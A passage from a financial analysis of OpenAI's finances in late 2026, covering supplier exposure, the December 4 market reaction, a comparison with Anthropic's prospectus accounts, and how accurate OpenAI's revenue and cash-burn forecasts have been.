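Suppliers could also accept less money or later payment. Amazon and Microsoft can afford to, but Oracle has borrowed heavily to build OpenAI's data centers. In *AI Patient Zero*, Dubitsky (2026), a persistent critic of Oracle's credit ratings, calculated that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion in contracted future revenue, or $299 billion, depends on OpenAI. This nearly matches the reported value of the OpenAI contract.

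Nvidia has already taken on some of the risk that OpenAI won't be able to pay. Huxiu reported that Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data center that OpenAI is renting. If OpenAI failed to pay the rent, Nvidia could lose more than three times what it invested in OpenAI in the February deal, so it has a strong reason to help before that happens.

A sale would be harder, because few companies could pay hundreds of billions of dollars, even in their own shares, and competition authorities would probably object to most of the possible buyers. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, would also have to agree. A government rescue is possible in principle, but in November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Since OpenAI has almost no lenders,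 its shareholders and suppliers would bear most of the losses in a collapse.

### Who lost money on December 4

The market's reaction on December 4, 2026, when the Journal reported OpenAI's revenue stall, shows which companies investors think depend on OpenAI.

| Company | Connection to OpenAI | Share price that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion of contracts | −12% |
| Nvidia | Investor, chip supplier and guarantor | about −8% |
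| Oracle | $300 billion contract | −7.8% |
| Anthropic | Competitor | roughly unchanged |

Anthropic's stable price suggests that investors did not take the news as a sign of weak demand for AI in general. CoreWeave's shares fell most, although its contracts are worth less than a tenth of Oracle's. The size of a contract therefore matters less than how well the supplier could survive losing it, and CoreWeave has a lot of debt and few other businesses. Nvidia's fall is weaker evidence because the Senate hearing the day before may have contributed to it.

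Lenders also reacted, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years rose by 21 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to a record 385, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞, 2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $385,000 a year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the price corresponds to about a 27% chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

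Most of this increase came before December 4. Insurance on Oracle had cost less than 60 basis points a year before Dubitsky wrote, and about 300 on November 12. In October, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) had already reported that investors were buying such insurance on Oracle and CoreWeave. The rating agency S&P had lowered Oracle's rating in July to one step above junk, the grade for risky debt. The OpenAI news therefore added to an existing worry about how much Oracle owes.

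OpenAI risks paying higher rent if its suppliers pass on their borrowing costs. The yield on Oracle's bonds due in 2036 rose to 8.91%, a record. In the earlier example of Oracle's OpenAI contract, paying that rate instead of 6% would raise Oracle's interest from $34 billion to $50 billion and cut the amount left for staff, maintenance and profit from $21 billion to about $5 billion. Oracle says it has already secured the funding for its current contract with OpenAI, so the higher rates mainly affect data centers that OpenAI has not yet ordered.

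## Anthropic's accounts as a comparison

Anthropic's models compete directly with OpenAI's, but Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $1.3 billion, or 4 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost $1.57 per dollar of revenue over the same period. If one laboratory can almost break even with this technology, much of OpenAI's loss must have causes other than the technology itself.

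Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus on October 26, before its stock listing, and added third-quarter results on November 2. The accounts are better evidence than OpenAI's leaked figures because US law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus. The annual accounts must be audited, but the quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

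### The two companies side by side

Most of Anthropic's figures in the next table come from Sacra's *Anthropic*. Anthropic reports one amount for "compute and infrastructure", which covers both serving customers and developing models. Separate figures for inference and research costs are therefore not available, and neither is a gross margin.

| $ billion | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
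| **Revenue** | | | | |
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic, counted OpenAI's way (estimate) | – | 4.3 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| OpenAI | 13.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| **Computing, research included** | | | | |
| Anthropic | about 7.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| OpenAI | 16.3 | – | – | – |
| **Operating result** | | | | |
| Anthropic | −2.1 (first half) | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | −20.9 | −9.3 | −12.3 | −13.5 |
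| **Adjusted operating result** | | | | |
| Anthropic | – | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| OpenAI | – | −7.0 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| **Cash flow** | | | | |
| Anthropic | – | – | +3.4 (first half) | +2.7 before equipment |
| OpenAI | about −8 | −3.7 | – | – |

Some of these numbers are calculated from reported figures. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Since Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. The computing costs for late 2025 and early 2026 come from the ratios of revenue to computing costs in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

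In 2025 Anthropic's finances looked no healthier than OpenAI's. It spent about $1.60 on computing for every dollar of revenue, while OpenAI's cloud bill came to $1.24 per dollar. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic's figure fell to 57 cents because its revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing costs were only 4.3 times as high. Anthropic came close to breaking even although it increased its computing spending faster than OpenAI plans to. OpenAI plans to spend about three times its 2025 bill in 2026.

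The cash figures differ even more. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in nine months. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used about $10 billion in total, not much more than OpenAI burned in 2025 alone.

### One profitable quarter

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. By June 2026 Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Actual revenue was 6% higher than forecast, and actual profit was 74% higher.

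The profit lasted one quarter. In the third, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, and the second quarter remains the only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The prospectus attributes the loss mainly to two items:

- **Short-term computing.** Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones.
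- **Donations.** It recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. It would also have avoided the loss if the same $5 billion of computing had cost 11% less. The extra cost of short-term computing may matter more than the donation, because it could recur. On the adjusted measure, which leaves out donations and pay in shares, Anthropic stayed profitable, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

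The second quarter was probably unusually good because demand had exceeded Anthropic's supply of chips. Revenue grew 144% that quarter, while computing costs grew only about 64%. In the third quarter, revenue grew 47% and computing costs grew 78%. Mowshowitz blamed the slower revenue growth partly on customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and on a strong competitor from OpenAI, and expected growth to pick up again. Anthropic warned investors that its losses would continue. The accounts show that a leading laboratory can make a profit, but not yet that it can do so every quarter.

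### Counting sales through cloud partners

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic counts these partners' share of the sales as revenue and records it as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). OpenAI leaves the partner's share out of its revenue for certain partner sales.

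Suppose that a customer pays $100 through a cloud marketplace. The cloud provider keeps $20, and answering the customer's requests costs $50.

| | Anthropic's method | OpenAI's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Computing | −$50 | −$50 |
| Partner's share | −$20 | – |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 37.5% |
| Operating margin | 30% | 37.5% |

Profit is the same under either method. Anthropic's method gives a higher gross margin because it leaves the partner's share out of direct costs, but a lower operating margin because it divides the same profit by more revenue.

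Anthropic's average payment to partners is not public. If partners keep 20% of half its sales, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 10%, as estimated in the first table. Third-quarter revenue would then be $15.3 billion, still about 50% more than OpenAI's. The two companies' revenue would be equal only if partners kept around 82% of what their customers pay. The difference in counting is therefore much too small to explain Anthropic's lead, and it has no effect on the difference in losses.

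### Why OpenAI loses so much more

Over the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI's operating loss was $33.8 billion larger than Anthropic's. OpenAI had $10.8 billion less revenue and $23 billion more in costs, so higher costs account for about two thirds of the difference. By OpenAI's way of counting, they account for almost four fifths.

**Research** is the largest part of the difference in costs. OpenAI's plan implied $24 billion of research compute for the nine months. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on all its computing, including serving customers. If between a third and two thirds of that was for research, OpenAI planned to spend $12 billion to $18 billion more on research compute than Anthropic did. That would be half to three quarters of the difference, or more if OpenAI exceeded its plan.

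Free users account for $4 billion to $5 billion over nine months, based on the earlier estimates of what they cost OpenAI. Anthropic lets people use Claude for free too, but on a much smaller scale. OpenAI also seems to have paid its staff at least $3.5 billion more in shares than Anthropic did.

**Business customers** explain much of Anthropic's faster growth. Usage fees, which rise when customers give Claude more work, made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months, and subscriptions made up 21%. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. The 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 in the past year paid an average of $2.2 million, as much as about 9,100 ChatGPT Plus subscribers.

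However, customer type alone cannot explain OpenAI's losses. Businesses now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue too, but its loss still grew in the third quarter. More business sales can reduce the loss only if OpenAI doesn't spend the extra gross profit on research.

**Price** is harder to judge. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic also sells stronger models at $4 and $20, and at $10 and $50. It estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 4% of third-quarter revenue. OpenAI has not published a similar estimate, although it cut the price of its cheapest models by far more.

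**Chips and contract terms** probably matter less than the other causes. Anthropic uses chips designed by Google as well as capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, while OpenAI has depended more on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers. Neither company publishes its cost per token, so any saving from Anthropic's chips is unknown. But about half of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter were for expensive short-term capacity, so unusually cheap contracts can hardly explain its small loss.

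OpenAI could also probably serve its customers at a profit. It planned to spend about $18 billion on non-research computing in 2026, half of its expected revenue. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on all computing, including research, in the second quarter. Serving customers therefore seems more profitable at Anthropic, but nothing about the technology requires OpenAI to lose more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

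Most of the extra cost comes from OpenAI's decisions to spend heavily on research and to run a huge free service. Its slower revenue growth is only partly a choice, since both companies wanted business customers but Anthropic attracted them sooner with its coding tools. If OpenAI had matched Anthropic's revenue without spending any more, it would still have lost about $24 billion in nine months.

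### Anthropic's own commitments

At the end of 2025, Amodei said "I’d rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" in an interview that Fortune (2026) quoted in June. Since then, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than the $710 billion in OpenAI's cloud contracts. Anthropic's commitment to Google grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two versions of the prospectus.

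Anthropic has longer to pay, with about $448 billion due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The increase is still steep. Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter were equivalent to $39 billion a year, and $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, these payments alone would exceed it, although the accounts would spread the cost of any purchased equipment over several years.

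Tully wrote that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its infrastructure contracts by value, based on seven contracts worth $630 billion in the first prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time. Customers have contracted for $13.8 billion in sales that Anthropic has not yet recorded as revenue, equal to 1.5% of its commitments. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is relying on customers who have not yet promised to buy.

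Anthropic has other risks. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Between 5% and 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its rules, so stricter enforcement would reduce sales. It has also committed at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models but compete with it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

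Anthropic's positive cash flow may not last either. It spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026, but it now plans to buy chips for some data centers instead of renting everything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that this should let Anthropic replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. But it has to pay for the chips before they earn anything. It can afford that for a while, because it had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

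### Whether OpenAI's larger spending could pay off

Anthropic's third quarter partly supports OpenAI's argument that too little computing is a bigger risk than too much. A company with enough long-term capacity would have paid less for the computing that Anthropic had to buy at short notice. But OpenAI also had to buy expensive capacity in 2025 despite its large commitments, because contracts for future data centers don't help with a current shortage.

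OpenAI hopes to earn advertising revenue from its free users. Anthropic has promised to keep advertising out of Claude, so it will not compete for that revenue. Each free user costs OpenAI only a few dollars a year, so serving them is fairly likely to pay for itself.

In early 2026, OpenAI planned to spend $91 billion more than Anthropic on research compute in 2028. At a gross margin of 60%, it would need about $152 billion of additional sales to recover the extra spending, which is more than the total revenue it expected in 2028. It could make those sales over several years, but they would have to come from having better models than it could have built on Anthropic's budget. So far, OpenAI's larger research budget has not produced a lasting lead. GPT-6 Astra's price advantage, for example, was short-lived.

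This could change if AI systems take over most AI research, because a laboratory with more chips could then run more automated researchers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve itself. If progress depends that much on computing, OpenAI's planned $121 billion would be worth more than current sales suggest. But Anthropic would have the same reason to spend more on research, and it has more revenue to pay for it.

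## How the forecast has changed and how accurate it has been

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to bring in $14 billion more cash than it spent from 2026 to 2030. By July 2026, it expected to spend $278 billion more than it brought in over the same five years, even though it had since doubled its revenue target for 2030. OpenAI made the forecast behind the April report between those two dates.

### Seven forecasts in two years

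The table lists the forecasts reported in the press since October 2024, in billions of dollars. In the cash flow columns, a minus sign means cash burn.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Five-year total | Revenue in 2030 | Computing through 2030 | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 120–160 | Profit in 2029 |
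| Early 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 | 174 | – | Cash in 2029 |
| September 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 | 200 | – | Cash in 2030 |
| Mid-2025 documents, published in November 2025 | 57% of revenue | 57% of revenue | Operating loss of 74 | – | – | – | about 200 | – | Profit by 2030 |
| February 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 | 282 | 600 or 665 | Cash in 2030, profit in the 2030s |
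| May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | −305 | – | – | – |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | −278 | 350 | 750 or 856 | – |
| December 2026 | −45 | −40 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Weinberg (2024) reported the October 2024 forecast in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*, an article for The Information. Li (2024), in *OpenAI Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026*, added that OpenAI expected to lose $44 billion in total from 2023 to 2028 and then make a $14 billion profit in 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $100 billion that year. OpenAI planned to spend $200 billion by the end of the decade, 60% to 80% of it on computing.

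The early 2025 revenue figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. Reuters' *OpenAI does not expect to be cash-flow positive until 2029* (2025) gave the same break-even year. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) compared these cash flows with the September 2025 forecast, which projected that OpenAI would burn a total of $115 billion through 2029.

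The table has eight rows for seven forecasts because the September and November 2025 reports almost certainly describe the same one. Smith wrote that OpenAI expected to burn 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027. The September figures work out to 57% for 2026 ($17 billion of $30 billion) and 58% for 2027 ($35 billion of $60 billion). Smith also put the $74 billion operating loss at about three quarters of 2028 revenue, which implies revenue of about $100 billion, the same as in the September report.

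OpenAI's cash burn forecasts rose because it planned to spend more. It never planned to sell less. Adding the burn to the expected revenue gives a rough figure for planned cash spending:

| Forecast | Revenue, 2026–2030 ($ billion) | Cash burn | Implied spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 468 | −14 | 454 |
| September 2025 | 535 | 69 | 604 |
| February 2026 | about 680 | 179 | about 860 |
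| July 2026 | 840 | 278 | 1,118 |

The minus sign in the first row means that OpenAI expected to end the period with more cash. The February revenue is September's total plus the 27% increase that The Information reported. Between early 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI added about $1.80 of spending to its plans for every dollar of revenue it added.

Model development accounts for a large part of the increase. OpenAI's planned 2026 spending on training and research computing rose from $15 billion in the October 2024 forecast to $19 billion in September 2025 and $32 billion in February 2026.

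### The February 2026 forecast

In the forecast behind the April report, OpenAI burns $218 billion in cash from 2026 to 2029 and generates $39 billion in 2030, for a net burn of $179 billion over the five years.

The $218 billion figure better shows how much money OpenAI needs, because the cash from 2030 will arrive too late to pay 2029's bills. The $179 billion figure is the right one to compare with other five-year totals. The $111 billion in The Decoder's headline is the difference, apart from rounding, between that figure and the $69 billion in the September forecast.

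OpenAI's expected cash flow for 2030 stayed close to $40 billion in the first three forecasts that include it, while expected revenue for that year rose from $174 billion to $282 billion. As a share of revenue, cash flow therefore fell from 24% to 14%, so a smaller percentage error in revenue or costs would now eliminate it.

### Whether July still shows positive cash flow in 2030

The Financial Times obtained the July presentation, which OpenAI had prepared for a computing deal. Bao Yilong attributed part of the $27 billion improvement since May to better sales than OpenAI had expected. The forecast five-year cash burn is still $99 billion higher than in February, if both forecasts use the same definition of cash flow.

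No published account of the presentation gives yearly figures, so it is unknown whether OpenAI still expected positive cash flow in 2030. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, Stan and Bao all give only the total. OpenAI expected to burn $82 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined in its February forecast, and $85 billion in its December forecast. If the July figure was similar, about $195 billion of the total was for 2028 through 2030.

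In February, OpenAI expected to burn a total of $136 billion in 2028 and 2029. If it still expected that in July, its forecast would imply burning another $59 billion in 2030 and not breaking even in cash that year. If it still expected to generate $39 billion in cash in 2030, its forecast burn for 2028 and 2029 would have to total $234 billion, 72% more than in February.

OpenAI has made such a large increase before. Between September 2025 and February 2026, it raised its expected cash burn for those two years from $55 billion to $136 billion and left its 2030 forecast almost unchanged. The presentation's other totals also don't show whether OpenAI will take in more cash than it spends in 2030. If it has $70 billion of other costs that year, it can do so only by keeping computing costs below $280 billion, or about a third of the five-year total. That is possible if computing spending levels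 off, as OpenAI's research budget did in the February forecast.

The answer also affects how much OpenAI has to raise. If the forecast for 2030 is still +$39 billion, OpenAI needs $317 billion by the end of 2029, more than the $278 billion reported in headlines.

### What the computing totals include

OpenAI's forecasts for computing are harder to compare than its cash flow, because every report describes them a little differently.

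| Total through 2030 ($ billion) | Forecast | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 600 | February | Total compute spending |
| 665 | February | Running and training AI |
| about 750 | July | Compute or cloud infrastructure |
| about 856 | July | Computing power and infrastructure |

The first two totals appeared within days of each other. Reuters, in the story The Manila Times carried, called the $600 billion a target, and it may be a rounder, more cautious figure for the public. The $665 billion could also include earlier spending, but the $16.3 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud services in 2025 would explain only a quarter of the gap.

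The $665 billion seems to cover only training and inference. Subtracting the $440 billion for training leaves $225 billion for running models, or about a third of the revenue OpenAI expected over the five years. That implies a gross margin of 67%, the top of the range it gave investors. Sales, administration and most staff costs would not fit into this total.

The Wall Street Journal reported the $750 billion figure on July 22, and Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, compared it with the $600 billion figure from February. The New York Times repeated the $750 billion figure on September 9, according to Bao Yilong and Zhang Yaqi (鲍奕龙, 张雅琦) of Wallstreetcn, so the second report was not another increase.

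The $856 billion figure is $106 billion higher than the $750 billion one, although OpenAI prepared both in the same month. The difference may depend on what "infrastructure" covers. In September 2025 OpenAI planned to invest nearly $100 billion in its own data centers and custom chips by 2030. If the larger total includes that investment and the smaller one covers only rented capacity, the two nearly agree. None of the reports confirms this.

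The increase since February is therefore probably smaller than the 43% from comparing $600 billion with $856 billion. Comparing the two narrower totals gives 25%, and comparing the two broader ones gives 29%. In either case, higher expected sales and higher cash burn could together pay for the whole increase, without extra financing from OpenAI's partners.

In November 2025, HSBC estimated $792 billion based on OpenAI's signed contracts, which is between the two July totals. Three months later, OpenAI gave investors a figure almost $200 billion lower. HSBC's contract-based estimate was closer to that figure than OpenAI's own target was.

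### Two mistakes in later reports

The summary above The Decoder's article makes the same mistake as Rolfes, calling the $665 billion "a cumulative cash burn". The article itself correctly describes the figure as the cost of training and operating models. The mistake makes OpenAI's need for outside money look almost four times as large as the $179 billion in the February forecast.

The other mistake is to treat the October 2024 forecast as new. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* attributes the $14 billion to "a new report" from The Information, but all its main figures match Weinberg's article from October 2024. The PC Gamer article refers to Nvidia's 2025 revenue in the past tense, which suggests it was written later. It also says that OpenAI burned only $340 million in the first half of its latest financial year, and wonders how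 that fits with losses of several billion. That figure is from the first half of 2024. OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

Readers who mistook OpenAI's old forecast of a $14 billion loss for a current one would have badly underestimated its losses. The forecast excludes share-based pay, so the closest comparison is the adjusted operating loss, which will probably reach about $40 billion in 2026.

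### The December 2026 revision

On December 1, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The two-year total has barely changed since the February forecast, but 2026's share of it has risen from 30% to 53%.

The totals are similar, but OpenAI's plan is now much larger. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). In February, it expected $30 billion and $62 billion.

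| $ billion, 2026 and 2027 together | February | December | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 92 | 140 | +48 |
| Cash burn | 82 | 85 | +3 |
| Implied spending | 174 | 225 | +51 |

OpenAI has added $51 billion of spending and expects extra revenue to pay for nearly all of it. Half of the added spending falls in 2026 and has mostly happened already, but $43 billion of the extra revenue is forecast for 2027.

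Part of OpenAI's 2026 overrun may be costs moved forward from 2027. Yang Liang mentioned two hardware projects, a custom AI chip called Jalapeno and a device for consumers. Broadcom plans to install 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno chips in its 2027 financial year, which began around the start of November 2026, so OpenAI could have had to pay for some of them in advance. However, the higher spending forecast for 2027 suggests that most of the overrun is additional spending.

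### How accurate the revenue forecasts were

The next table compares forecasts with results. The 2026 results are OpenAI's own estimates from December.

| Forecast | Revenue in 2025 ($ billion) | Revenue in 2026 | Cash burn in 2025 | Cash burn in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 11.6 | – | – | – |
| Early 2025 | 12.7 | 29.4 | 7 | 8 |
| September 2025 | 13.0 | 30 | 9 | 17 |
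| February 2026 | – | 30 | – | 25 |
| July 2026 | – | 36 | – | – |
| **Result** | **13.1** | **35** | **8** | **45** |

OpenAI's forecasts of its yearly revenue have been accurate, though usually a little too low. Revenue in 2025 was 13% above the earliest forecast and 3% above the one that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (2025) reported in March. Revenue in 2026 will be 17% to 19% above the three forecasts that OpenAI made by February. Only the July forecast of $36 billion was slightly too high.

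Reuters reported an even better result for 2025, with revenue of $13 billion against a projection of $10 billion. All the dated forecasts for total revenue are higher than $10 billion. The projection may have been older or more cautious, and it should not count as a typical OpenAI forecast.

OpenAI's forecasts of total revenue were more accurate than its forecasts for individual products. In early 2025 OpenAI expected about $3 billion in revenue that year from AI agents, and SoftBank planned to spend $3 billion a year on them. By September OpenAI had cut its estimate for agents to about $1 billion and raised its estimate for ChatGPT from $8 billion to almost $10 billion, which left the total unchanged. According to Zitron's figures, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025. OpenAI also missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but met its revenue forecast.

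This weakens the evidence for 2030 somewhat. ChatGPT subscriptions made up for weak sales of agents because subscriptions were by far the largest product and growing fast. A shortfall of, say, $50 billion in advertising would be harder for another product to offset.

OpenAI has been less accurate about annualized revenue. In October it told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, which now looks out of reach. A shortfall late in the year has little effect on that year's total revenue, because most of it has already come in, but has a large effect on the next year's.

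### How accurate the cash burn forecasts were

OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 was also close to forecast, at $8 billion against forecasts of $7 billion and $9 billion. Supplier credits and unpaid bills helped keep it there, even though the accounts show costs of $34 billion, far more than the roughly $22 billion of spending in the mid-2025 documents.

The $9 billion figure in those documents was almost certainly expected cash burn, because it matches the burn in the September forecast, but Fortune called it a net loss. Comparing it with the actual net loss of $38.5 billion would therefore make the forecast look much less accurate than it was.

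OpenAI's forecasts of its 2026 cash burn were far too low. The company will burn 5.6 times the amount it forecast in early 2025, 2.6 times its September 2025 forecast and 1.8 times its February 2026 forecast. The last forecast is the most worrying because OpenAI made it after the year had begun.

Burn is harder to forecast than revenue because it is the difference between two large numbers. If a company expects revenue of $30 billion and spending of $55 billion, spending 10% more than planned raises its burn by 22%. Spending is a fairer test of OpenAI's forecasting, but its spending forecasts were also poor. OpenAI's implied spending of $80 billion in 2026 is 45% more than it planned in February and more than twice what it planned in early 2025.

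Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization* reported Deutsche Bank's estimate for 2024 to 2029. That estimate was higher than the $118 billion OpenAI then expected to burn, but far below OpenAI's next forecast.

In October 2024, OpenAI forecast that it would have $100 billion in revenue and make its first profit in 2029. It now expects to pass that revenue figure in 2027 but not to make a profit until 2030 or later.

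### What this implies for 2030

Errors in past forecasts suggest that overspending is a bigger risk to the 2030 forecast than a revenue shortfall. In February OpenAI forecast 2030 revenue of $282 billion and positive cash flow of $39 billion, which implies spending of about $243 billion. If revenue meets the forecast, spending 16% above plan would reduce cash flow to zero.

If OpenAI repeated its 2026 forecasting errors in 2030, its revenue would be $330 billion, 17% above the February forecast, and its spending would be $354 billion, 45% above the forecast. It would then burn about $24 billion in the year it expected to start generating cash.

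The example may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI controls much of its spending. It overspent in 2026 just after investors had promised it $122 billion, and overspending would be harder if they offered less. The example may also be too optimistic, because the February forecast covered a year that was already under way, and forecasts made four years ahead usually have larger errors.

OpenAI earned its good record on revenue with more modest forecasts than its current ones. In February it expected revenue of $62 billion for 2027. If it beat that by 17%, as it did for 2026, revenue would be about $73 billion, which is $32 billion below the latest forecast. At a 50% gross margin, the shortfall would raise the 2027 cash burn from $40 billion to $56 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI expected in February. The total burn for 2026 and 2027 would be $101 billion instead of $85 billion.

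Two years of results can't prove much about how accurate OpenAI's forecasts are. The forecasts build on one another, so three forecasts that were too low for 2026 are closer to one mistake than to three. Even if OpenAI were equally likely to beat or miss its revenue forecasts, it would have a one in four chance of beating them two years in a row. OpenAI also made its September 2025 forecast for that year when the year was already two thirds over.

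The forecasts that can be checked so far were made at most about two years ahead, and the first projected profit is at least three years away. The results for 2027 will be a harder test than those for 2025 or 2026, because to meet its forecast OpenAI has to triple its revenue while burning slightly less cash than this year.
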